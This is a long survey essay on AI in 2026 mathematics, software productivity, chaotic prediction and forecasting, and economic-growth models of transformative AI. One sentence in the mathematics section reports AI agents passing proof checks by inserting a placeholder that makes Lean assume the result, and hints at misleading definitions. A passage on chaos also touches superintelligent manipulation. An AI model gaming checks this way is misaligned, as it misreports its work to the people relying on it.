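AI has nevertheless helped solve some famous open problems. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture, which he found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to move each point of a space to another point. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if this number is the same everywhere and isn't zero, another polynomial map can undo the first, so no two points can land in the same place.

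Alpöge's map works in three dimensions. Its determinant is constant, but it sends different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. Adding coordinates that the map leaves alone gives a counterexample in every higher dimension. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that other researchers verified the counterexample within a day in Isabelle, another proof checker. People had failed to find such a map for decades, but checking one takes only routine algebra. Liu adds that experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which is still open.

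OpenAI made the largest release on 6 October, publishing 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The number of families is about 9% of the number of problems, but this isn't a success rate because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that the company should also publish the problems its model failed to solve.

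OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction the other two depended on. The company revised 14 more. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, examined 38 of the most prominent families and found 19 whose main result was labeled as having a Lean proof, but did not run any of the Lean code.

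### What others have checked

The table lists the main results of 2026 and the checks that followed by late November.

| Result | Announced | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Disproof of Erdős's conjecture on how many pairs among *n* points can be exactly one unit apart (OpenAI) | May | Nine mathematicians verified and explained the argument |
| Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture (Alpöge with Claude) | July | Other researchers verified it in Isabelle |
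| Proof that the flow of a fluid under an added force can break down (OpenAI) | September | OpenAI supplied a Lean proof, but outside researchers found that it differs from the paper |
| 722 manuscripts (OpenAI) | October | Fewer than half of the main results have Lean proofs, and none had passed peer review when Xie surveyed them |
| Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis (Alpöge with Claude) | November | Lean's users and several independent programs accepted it |
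| Proof that a fluid flow can break down without an added force (Buckmaster and Alpöge with AI) | November | Nobody had checked it independently when Liu wrote |

The Riemann Hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. If true, it sharply limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. Alpöge released his proof on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean code, with a four-page note instead of a conventional paper.

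The community of Lean users checked the proof in one day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the checks. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, which experts had carefully vetted. Several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Sutherland separately confirmed that its main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

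The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

### What a correct proof can leave open

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but not that this statement is the one the author announced. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's October release, in which a theorem in one manuscript requires a two-dimensional object but the Lean version omits this condition. OpenAI acknowledges the difference in its documentation.

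The September result on fluids has a larger mismatch. OpenAI's model had worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the paper with the Lean code, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the two don't correspond. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's, and OpenAI agrees that its models may have found two proofs. Mathematicians who want to learn from the discovery therefore can't rely on the paper to explain the proof that the computer checked.

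A correct proof may also establish less than its publicity suggests. In October OpenAI announced a model's proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the basis of particle physics, exists in a precise mathematical sense. Peter Woit of Columbia University argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the proof establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official statement of the prize problem explicitly excludes.

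The Riemann proof largely avoided these difficulties because a vetted statement was already in Mathlib. Most new theorems have no such statement, so someone has to write one, and even careful people make mistakes. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 statements that specialists translated into Lean by hand and then reviewed. AI systems later found mistakes in 11 of the translations. In seven other cases, the systems found that the original paper had left out an assumption its theorem needed.

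AI systems also exploit gaps in the checks. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an audit that rejected 19 of 44 proofs that had compiled, because they used a placeholder that makes Lean assume the result. Reviewers can easily search for that placeholder once they know about it, but misleading definitions are harder to find.

Even when the statement is right, people may not understand the proof. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recalls that a senior colleague found OpenAI's paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, had he received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge admits he published his Riemann argument "before having mastered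 a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". His work with AI had produced more than 250,000 pages.

### More code, few extra users

The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared how much code programmers write, how much software they release and how much of it people download. They found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

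Jones's model could explain the first gap. Suppose each release needs coding and other work, such as design and review, and neither can replace the other. If coding used to take about 36% of the time, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast but leaves the rest unchanged, releases will come 1.3 times as fast. Even infinitely fast coding would make them come only 1.56 times as fast. Coding's real share of the time may be different, because 180% is the top of the range and some of the extra activity may have produced code that nobody needed.

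He and colleagues followed 802 developers and found a larger gain. The developers merged roughly twice as much work into shared programs, and human review became the constraint. Merged work measures progress better than coding activity does because it usually excludes code that reviewers rejected, but it doesn't measure whether the program became more useful to anyone.

Research requires more judgement than most programming. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents unpublished research questions from two machine-learning papers. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers gave a similar result.

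These were only two cases, and both companies have since released stronger models. The judges had also worked on the same questions themselves, so they were well informed but perhaps harder to persuade that another approach was good. Still, the study shows that an agent can build and run an experiment without producing a result that experts accept as an answer to the question. Programming tests usually measure these two abilities together.

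### Checking, choosing and finding users

The findings of the software studies and the disputes in mathematics have a common cause. When AI makes answers easy to produce, people spend more of their time deciding which questions are worth asking, checking the answers, and finding someone who can use them.

Suppose a team submits 10 changes to its program each week and has time to review 12. If AI raises the number submitted to 30, the team can still approve at most 12, so its output rises by 20% while the queue grows by 18 changes a week. An AI that wrote twice as many changes would make the queue grow faster without raising output. An AI that made fewer mistakes could help more, but only if reviewers had good reason to check its work less carefully.

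Skipping the review lets errors spread into later work. If 1% of accepted results are wrong and a new proof relies on 20 of them, the chance that all 20 are sound is about 82% (0.99²⁰). OpenAI's sign error spread this way, from one manuscript to two others. Mathematicians have always made mistakes, but they used to produce papers slowly enough for specialists to catch many of the important errors before others built on them.

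Choosing questions also takes expertise. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to 10 "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, corrected him. Bloom marks a problem as open when he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had usefully found published solutions he had missed, but had solved nothing new. Later models did solve open Erdős problems, though Liu says mathematicians generally regard the ones solved by January 2026 as relatively easy.

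Liu divides mathematical research into six stages: discovering a conjecture, solving it, verifying the solution, understanding it, communicating it and applying it. The best AI systems have made most of their visible progress on solving. Liu's group builds AI systems for solving and verification, and doesn't claim that these are all of research.

### Could AI remove the new limits too?

An optimist can reply that review has only recently become the bottleneck. Developers had less reason to automate it while people wrote most of the code and proofs. If AI learned to write proofs within a few years, it might learn to check and explain them just as quickly.

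Mathematics provides good evidence for this. OpenAI said that its model took about 88 hours to solve its version of the fluid problem and only 17 more to write and verify the Lean proof. The AI audit of the *Annals* statements found errors that human reviewers had missed, and by 2 October one AI prover had written formal proofs for 40 of the 50 statements. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes AI agents that translate whole research papers into Lean. All the resulting projects compile without placeholders, and the researchers repaired every mismatch they identified.

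AI can also check proofs in ordinary language. Liu describes OSVerify, in which one agent proposes possible errors in a proof and another decides whether they are real. It found mistakes in 11 OpenAI preprints that the company's own model had overlooked. In a number theory manuscript, it found an error that three leading AI systems had missed over 12 rounds of review. OSVerify ran on GPT-5.6 Sol for that manuscript, while one of the three systems used the newer GPT-6 Astra. Organising the check better therefore seems to have mattered more than using a smarter model. However, Liu's group built OSVerify and selected these examples, so an independent test would be more convincing.

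Even explanation may become faster. Woit, who is critical of OpenAI's announcement, notes that within hours of the Yang–Mills code's release, other groups were using AI agents to write explanations of it. Several mathematicians also suspect that OpenAI's model chose some of the questions in the October release, because they seemed too specific, or too contrary to expert opinion, for anyone at the company to have thought of them. OpenAI did not comment when *Scientific American* asked about this.

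The optimist's case is strongest for the correctness of proofs. Lean's kernel checks each proof itself, so nobody has to trust the system that wrote it. Checking that the statement means what people think it means takes more judgement, but the *Annals* audit shows that AI is already helping with that too. If this continues, correctness may soon stop being a serious limit in much of mathematics.

Software review is harder to automate completely. Programmers can prove that code meets a precise specification, but a company often learns what its customers want only after they have used the product. A reviewer that runs on the same model as the programmer may also share its blind spots, as OpenAI's model seems to have done with its own preprints. AI can write better software and clearer advertisements, but people still have limited time to use new programs.

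### Solved and useful

A result can be correct and important to specialists without making anyone's life better. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts concerns multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers that computer graphics and AI depend on. The usual method takes about *n*³ steps for two *n*-by-*n* grids. The manuscript claims that about *n*^2.25 steps are enough for very large grids, which would beat every earlier bound. But as Xie notes, the proof doesn't give an algorithm, so even if the theorem is right, engineers can't use it to make graphics faster.

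The Riemann proof is similar. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers that always gives the right answer if a more general form of the Riemann Hypothesis is true. Alpöge's code also proves a general form for the functions that matter to Miller's test, so the test no longer depends on an unproven assumption. But since 2002 mathematicians have had another fast test that needs no such assumption. The software that creates encryption keys uses a quicker random test whose chance of error is already negligible, so the proof adds little for its users.

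The clearest benefits so far are within mathematics. Xie took a lemma from one OpenAI manuscript on the limits of simple computing circuits and reports using it to extend the result from three-layer circuits to circuits with any fixed number of layers. If both arguments hold up, people have already built on an AI-generated idea. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) raises the possibility that such advances could speed up discoveries in medicine and engineering. The economist Noah Smith observes on his blog, Noahpinion, that AI can now solve famous problems, yet "the world remains much the same".

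Software has more immediate users, and the download figures may leave out some of the gains. An update can make a program safer or faster without attracting new users, and companies write a lot of software that the public never downloads. To find out whether these users are better off, researchers would have to measure things like hours saved or failures avoided.

It is also too early to judge the mathematics by its applications. In 1640, Pierre de Fermat stated a theorem about prime numbers that had little practical use until 1977, when three researchers built the RSA encryption system on a generalisation of it. Some theorems from 2026 may become as useful. A faster prover wouldn't have helped Fermat find an application, because there were no computer networks to protect in 1640.

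## Prediction: where more intelligence stops helping

Forecasting, unlike proving a theorem, depends on measurements, which are never exact. In chaotic systems, a tiny error at the start soon grows large enough to ruin the forecast, and no amount of reasoning can recover the missing information. These systems are the clearest case in which the marginal return to intelligence falls towards zero.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

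In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, reduces a pinball table to three disks at the corners of a triangle. Each disk has a radius of 2 cm, and the gaps between them are at least 5 cm wide. The table is level and frictionless, and the player tries to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

Suppose two balls approach a disk on parallel paths, a tiny distance *d* apart. Because the disk is curved, they strike it at slightly different angles. For a nearly head-on hit on a disk of radius *R*, the angles differ by *d*/*R*, and the bounce doubles the difference. After crossing a gap of width *L*, the balls are about 2*Ld*/*R* apart. With Heninger's measurements, 2*L*/*R* is 5, so each bounce multiplies the distance by five, and glancing hits multiply it by more.

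After 12 bounces, the distance between the two balls has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, roughly the width of an atom, has become 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit the middle of a disk that the other misses.

Better measurement helps surprisingly little. The table shows how many bounces it takes for different starting errors to reach 2 cm.

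| Error in the ball's starting position | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | 3.3 |
| 0.0001 mm | 7.6 |
| 0.0000001 mm (an atom's width) | 11.9 |

Each row is a thousand times more precise than the one above but adds only about 4.3 bounces, because 5 to the power of 4.3 is about 1,000.

Heninger argues that no intelligence could predict a pinball's path past 12 bounces, because of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. Under this principle, fixing an object's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. But for something as heavy as a pinball, the effect matters only at scales far smaller than an atom. If it were the only limit, an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second would stay predictable for a little over 20 bounces. The vibrating atoms on the surfaces of the ball and the disks are a likelier reason for a limit near 12. The higher limit makes little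 practical difference, because predicting the extra bounces would require measurements more than ten million times finer than an atom.

### Playing well without predicting

Expert pinball players succeed by keeping the ball out of the game's unpredictable region, not by trying to predict 12 bounces. As Heninger notes, they catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at a ramp that scores points and sends it back to the flippers.

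*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that when chaos keeps an agent from making better predictions, the agent can't make better plans either, so intelligence becomes much less useful. Commenters on the paper's LessWrong copy disputed that better plans require better predictions. One pointed out that people deal with the weather by preparing for whatever comes as well as by forecasting it. Another wrote that a well-designed AI would look for plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things.

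Chaos can even make a system easier to steer, because a small push now has a large effect later. If a machine could measure the pinball's position to within 0.1 mm after every bounce and nudge the ball before the next, the error would grow to only about half a millimetre between measurements. The machine could keep the ball between the disks indefinitely, although it couldn't predict the ball's position four bounces ahead.

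This kind of control lasts only as long as the machine keeps measuring and correcting. Other commenters added that it is much harder against an opponent, especially one who reacts faster. Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the human brain might similarly protect people from manipulation by a superintelligence. That protection seems weak, because a con artist can respond to what the victim has just said without knowing what the victim will say next week.

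Chaos therefore limits long forecasts of particular events, and plans that nobody can correct once started. It limits control and design much less. An engineer building a bridge needs to know how strong the wind can get, but not on which day. Heninger and Johnson accept that such statistics often remain predictable when individual events do not, though in some chaotic systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably. For new technology, irreversible cases are the most troubling. A company can recall a faulty drug, but if it releases an organism that spreads by itself, it may learn about the harm too late to do anything.

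### Is two weeks the limit for weather?

Machine learning has recently greatly improved forecasts of the weather, the standard example of a chaotic system. Traditional forecasts use physical equations to calculate how the atmosphere will move. Researchers now also train neural networks on about 40 years of past weather to predict the atmosphere 6 to 24 hours ahead, then feed each prediction back in to forecast further ahead. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) report that these networks beat the best physics-based models on many common measures of accuracy, using a tiny fraction of the computation.

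Earlier scientists had good reasons to think this impossible. By one estimate, forecasting from past records alone would take about 10³⁰ years of data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the networks succeed partly because their training data leave out small, fast motions of the air. Errors normally spread from these motions to large weather systems. A network can learn the average effect of the small motions without simulating them, so it avoids much of the error they cause.

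To test this, the team compared versions of Pangu-Weather, a model from Huawei. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version that moves one hour at a time, and so learns from data with more of the fast motion, does so for only 2.0 days. The hourly version also has to take 24 times as many steps, which may explain part of the difference. The networks also struggle with extremes unlike anything in their records, which may be when an accurate forecast matters most.

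None of this removes the supposed limit of about two weeks on forecasting individual weather systems. That limit depends on a more severe kind of chaos than pinball's. In Heninger's game, every error grows at the same rate, so each halving of the measurement error lets us predict the same number of extra bounces, until the measurements reach the scale of atoms. In physics-based simulations of the atmosphere, smaller errors grow faster, so each halving extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first halving added four days, the second two, the third one, and so on, the total gain could never exceed eight days.

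The two-week figure goes back to a 1966 study that found errors doubling every five days in an early computer model. More recent simulations put the limit at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged all these figures with GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind. For 732 starting times in 2020, they repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions until GraphCast's forecast came as close as possible to the weather that followed. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere, yet they reduced the ten-day forecast error by an average of 86%. A set of 61 forecasts run with more precise arithmetic stayed useful for 27.5 days.

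Nobody could have made these forecasts in advance, because finding the right adjustments required knowing the outcome. Vonich and Hakim claimed only that good starting conditions exist. They argued that if a forecast from the right starting conditions can follow the real weather for a month, the large-scale atmosphere must be predictable at least that far ahead.

But the adjustments might have been correcting GraphCast's own mistakes instead of errors in the starting conditions. When Vonich and Hakim put the same adjusted conditions into Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. They then left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) reports that this reduced the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the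 79% from adjusting the starting conditions.

Either change can produce nearly the same improvement, so the improvement doesn't show which of the two was wrong to begin with. Both methods may also be overfitting, meaning they match one stretch of weather without learning anything that would help predict the next. The two researchers now say they are less certain that their 30-day result reveals a longer limit. Their work is a good reason not to treat two weeks as a fixed limit, but it doesn't show forecasters how to predict further ahead.

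### Irreducible error in world events

Nobody has equations for wars and elections, so nobody can calculate how far ahead they are predictable. Forecasters still face irreducible error, which is the error that would remain even if they used all the available information perfectly.

The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, shows how this error can hide differences in skill. It is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose the best possible forecast for a certain kind of event is 70%. A forecaster who always says 70% will average 0.21, the lowest average possible, and one who always says 60% will average 0.22. Even someone who always says 50% will average 0.25. It would take many questions to tell the first two forecasters apart.

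In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They thought this especially true of human teams using simple software. They argued that chess is one of relatively few tasks where human limitations leave machines a lot of room to do better, while in many others irreducible error is high and people are already close to the limit.

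The best human forecasters set a high standard. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that respected analysts disagreed about almost everything in the Cold War. Tetlock collected their predictions, found them very poor, and later identified a small group of amateurs and professionals, the "superforecasters", who did much better. He now heads the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, a continuing test of human and AI forecasting.

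In February 2026, professional forecasters still outperformed AI. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass its professionals by mid-2027. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute had found the best AI systems statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans on ForecastBench. Harford gives scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for standard language models.

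Then, on 5 September, an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, who answered questions about events over the summer, such as the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning system, says he spent less than 150 hours on it and a couple of thousand dollars on computing and data.

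The systems seem to owe much of their success to how much they read. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes how Preseen's system interpreted election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. The system can do in half an hour what would take the author a week. Doing more research in less time doesn't require better judgement.

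Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, but only narrowly. A tie on ForecastBench isn't meaningfully better performance, and one cup isn't conclusive because the best humans don't necessarily enter. Telling the Future compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. The cup also covers only four months, and human teams can use AI for their own research, which makes the contest harder to define. But AI caught up within about 15 months of the prediction, and no result so far suggests that it will stop at parity.

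People may still be better than AI at harder kinds of question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that experts at the Forecasting Research Institute think AI is still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. People need such forecasts to choose a good policy, because they have to compare the results of different choices.

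### Is there room above the best forecasters?

Whether AI will pull far ahead depends on how much of the remaining error is irreducible. The researcher Daniel Reeves thinks most of it may be. In a 2010 study he co-authored, prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, were only 3% more accurate than simple statistical models at predicting sports results and 6% more accurate at predicting box-office revenue.

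In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander replies that sport is a poor guide because leagues try to keep it unpredictable. They use salary caps and player drafts to make teams more equal, since few people would watch a game whose winner was certain. In the sports study, the markets' Brier scores were about 0.04 better than always guessing 50%. Metaculus's professional forecasters, who answer mostly geopolitical questions, beat the same baseline by 0.13.

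This shows that geopolitics is more predictable than sport, but not how much better than the professionals a forecaster could be. Alexander offers rough guesses on a scale where an average person scores 0, professional superforecasters 35 and perfect foresight 100. He calculates that AI could reach 56 or 65 if the next advance is as large as certain earlier ones. But the dispute is about whether another advance of that size is possible, so he assumes much of what he needs to show. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans.

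Comparing people gives better evidence. A 2015 study found that superforecasters could judge events 300 days away about as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. Predicting world events is therefore not like predicting Heninger's pinball, where a large improvement adds only a few more bounces, at least in the range between ordinary and excellent forecasters. There is little evidence either way about forecasters above that range.

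### Chollet's conjecture

The AI researcher François Chollet has proposed that intelligence has an upper limit. In posts from March 2026, which Noah Smith quotes in Noahpinion, he calls intelligence a "conversion ratio". He compares improving it to making a ball rounder, rather than to making a tower ever taller, as people often imagine. Once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere, further work makes little difference.

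If an engine already turns 80% of the usable energy in its fuel into motion, a perfect engine would get only 1.25 times as much from the same fuel. If it turns 1% into motion, a perfect engine would get a hundred times as much. The consequences of Chollet's conjecture therefore depend on how close humans are to the optimum. He believes smart individuals are close to it but not quite there, though nobody has measured the distance.

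Chollet accepts that machines have other advantages, such as speed, a larger working memory and perfect recall. He argues that people can get most of these from notebooks, computers and other tools. This part of the conjecture matters most for technology, because inventors rarely work without such tools.

The recent successes in mathematics don't refute him, since they may come from faster search and better recall instead of better reasoning. But if every success can be attributed to speed or memory, the conjecture becomes very hard to test. Testing it requires an independent measure of how well a system converts information into skill, given the same data and time as a person.

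### Smith's three routes

Smith suggested a year before Chollet's posts that people may already be near the maximum in some kinds of thinking. He argues that machines could transform production in three ways, even if they never reason much better than people.

Companies can replicate machine intelligence by building more data centres and robots, while the number of human thinkers depends on birth rates, which are falling. Each person could then direct many machines, much as industrial workers came to use far more machinery than craftsmen had. This would increase cognitive labour, and as in Kording and Marinescu's model, the value of the increase would depend on how quickly physical capacity grew with it.

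Another is capturing know-how that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chipmaking machines that are so smooth that, if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. According to Smith, nobody at Zeiss fully knows how they do it, because the skill consists of many small tricks spread among employees. Chinese companies that refine rare-earth metals have a similar advantage, built up over four decades. Smith imagines a competitor recording its workers with cameras and sensors, and using AI to find and test small improvements. Many tests would fail, so the factory would still need time to run them, but lagging companies might catch up in years instead of decades.

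His third route relies on what he calls "cloud laws", regularities that are too complicated for a person to grasp or explain but still predictable. Linguists never found simple rules that fully describe how people communicate, yet language models write fluently. Smith suggests that economies, plasmas and turbulent air might have similar regularities. If so, he argues, Chollet is wrong about groups of people with ordinary tools, because they can share only the patterns they can put into words.

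Weather forecasting is a promising example. The networks that Hassanzadeh and colleagues studied capture the average effect of small air movements, even though nobody has stated a rule for it. But the networks have trouble with unprecedented extremes, which shows a danger in relying on cloud laws, since it is hard to know where a regularity stops holding when nobody can state it.

### What would separate the two views

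Smith and Chollet could both be right that individual human reasoning is close to its optimum. They differ on whether people with ordinary tools can match what machines gain from being computers. An experiment could test this by giving an AI system and a team of experts the same data on something like a chemical process, and letting the experts use any software except AI. If the team nearly caught up given more time, that would support Chollet. If the AI stayed far ahead on new cases however long the experts worked, and nobody could explain the pattern it was using, that would support Smith's cloud laws. The cases would have to be new because a system can match old data by overfitting.

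Smith's other routes need different tests. To study replication, a company could spend the same amount on many copies of one model and on fewer copies of a smarter one, then compare the results. To study unwritten know-how, researchers could install the same sensors in several lagging factories, give the AI to only some of those factories, and compare costs and defects. National productivity figures would be much less informative because they would rise whether machines reasoned better or there were more of them.

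Forecasting offers the easiest test of how close people are to the limit of predictive accuracy. Researchers could give each new generation of AI fresh questions while keeping its tools and sources the same. If accuracy levelled off near that of superforecasters while the same models kept improving at mathematics, irreducible error would be a likely reason, though poor training or missing data could also cause a plateau. If AI became much more accurate than the best human teams, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would be wrong, and much of the error they considered irreducible would turn out to be reducible.

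## Economic growth: forecasting change without assuming what intelligence can do

Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy usually start from a prediction about how intelligent machines will become. In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama describes serious discussions of rich economies growing by 10, 15 or 20% a year with superintelligent AI, when 2–3% now counts as substantial. Even if such AI is built on schedule, that growth doesn't automatically follow, so a forecaster can treat it as a separate question.

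### A definition based on effects

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy left that question open when he defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution.

Most rival terms describe what a machine can do. Artificial general intelligence, for example, usually means a machine that could perform any intellectual task a person can. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that such terms imply we should worry mainly about systems that are human-like or very general. Karnofsky's term also covers a system that only interprets surveillance data, or one that only designs experiments, if it speeds up science enough.

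He added a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways. It qualifies if it can do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that goes on to cause such a transition. It also qualifies if it can do the tasks that account for most full-time jobs, or for more than half of all wages, at about the cost of employing people. Finally, it qualifies if it drives the transition itself, as surveillance or autonomous weapons might.

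The test about jobs concerns what AI is able to do, whatever effect it has. If AI could do most jobs but laws and customers kept people in them, it would meet the detailed definition but not the original one. Karnofsky accepts that neither definition implies the other, though he thinks anything that meets the detailed one would quite likely meet the original too. That judgement assumes that people would use the ability.

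The definition also leaves open whether the change will be good and when it will come. Karnofsky thought "very high uncertainty" was the only defensible position on timing, but he put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He relied partly on long discussions with three technical advisers, including Amodei.

People also disagree about how large a change the term "transformative AI" requires. According to *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, some use it for changes like those electricity brought, and others only for change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy later published a note stressing that it used the term to mean an extremely large change.

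### Many services instead of one agent

Drexler, who had proposed molecular manufacturing, described how such a transition could happen without a superintelligent agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he suggested that AI would develop as a growing collection of services, each with a limited task such as translating a text, designing a circuit or testing a program. Some services would develop new ones. Together they could eventually do any task people wanted, although no single system would have all the abilities or pursue long-term goals of its own.

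In Drexler's version of Good's intelligence explosion, the feedback runs through a research industry instead of a single self-improving machine. One AI service proposes a better training method, another tests it, and a third uses it to train an improved translator. Technology could advance very quickly this way without a superintelligent agent, while people still decided what to build.

The main objection is that somebody has to combine the services, and a single system that understands the whole project may do that better than a manager with fifty separate tools. Customers may pay for such a system. Developments since 2019 only partly match Drexler's picture. Chan and colleagues report that research staff at leading AI companies now delegate core tasks to teams of AI systems. This division of labour resembles his, but the team members are usually copies of one very general model rather than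 specialists.

### The case for a century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the most detailed case for very fast technological progress, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI will probably bring a century of progress in less than ten years. They count those years from soon after "parity", the point at which AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers do. They expect parity within two decades, perhaps much sooner.

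Their argument compares the growth of human and AI cognitive labour. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. The computing power available to run AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and efficiency gains let the same computing power run about ten times as many copies of an equally able model each year. Together, the two AI trends multiply AI research effort by 25 each year.

People barely notice such growth until AI does a sizeable share of the work. Suppose people contribute 100 units of research effort and AI contributes 1. A year later, people contribute 104 and AI contributes 25. After another year, people contribute 108 and AI contributes 625.

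To turn effort into progress, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard formula from growth economics:

g = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here *g* is the growth rate of technology, *S* is total research effort, *A* is the level that technology has already reached, and α (alpha) is a constant. They set λ (lambda) at 0.75 because researchers duplicate one another's work. At that value, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about 30 times as fast. They set β (beta) at 2.4 because discoveries get harder to make. With that β, each doubling of the technology level cuts the growth rate to about a fifth unless research effort rises.

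If research effort grows by 4% a year, technology eventually grows by 1.25% a year (0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4). A century at that rate multiplies the level of technology by about 3.5. Making the same progress in a decade requires growth of 12.5% a year, which takes 21.5 times as much research effort at the start, since 21.5^0.75 is about 10. Effort then has to grow by 40% a year to offset the increasing difficulty of research, so it multiplies by another 29 over the decade. The total increase is about 620-fold, or roughly a thousandfold if the effort builds up gradually.

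They project that AI would easily exceed that. In their conservative scenario, the largest training runs stop growing and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement, yet research effort still grows fivefold a year after parity, or ten-million-fold in a decade. According to the formula, that would bring more than 300 years of progress.

Projections like this assume that fast growth will last. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) describes a 1960 model in which the world's population would become infinite by 2026 if its growth kept accelerating as it had. Growth slowed instead. Thorstad mainly disputes a stronger claim, that AI will make itself orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and he says that weaker economic claims deserve separate consideration. MacAskill and Moorhouse need only a thousandfold increase for their argument, so it could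 hold even if most of their projected ten-million-fold increase never happened, provided that research is limited by a lack of thinking.

### Whether thinking can replace equipment

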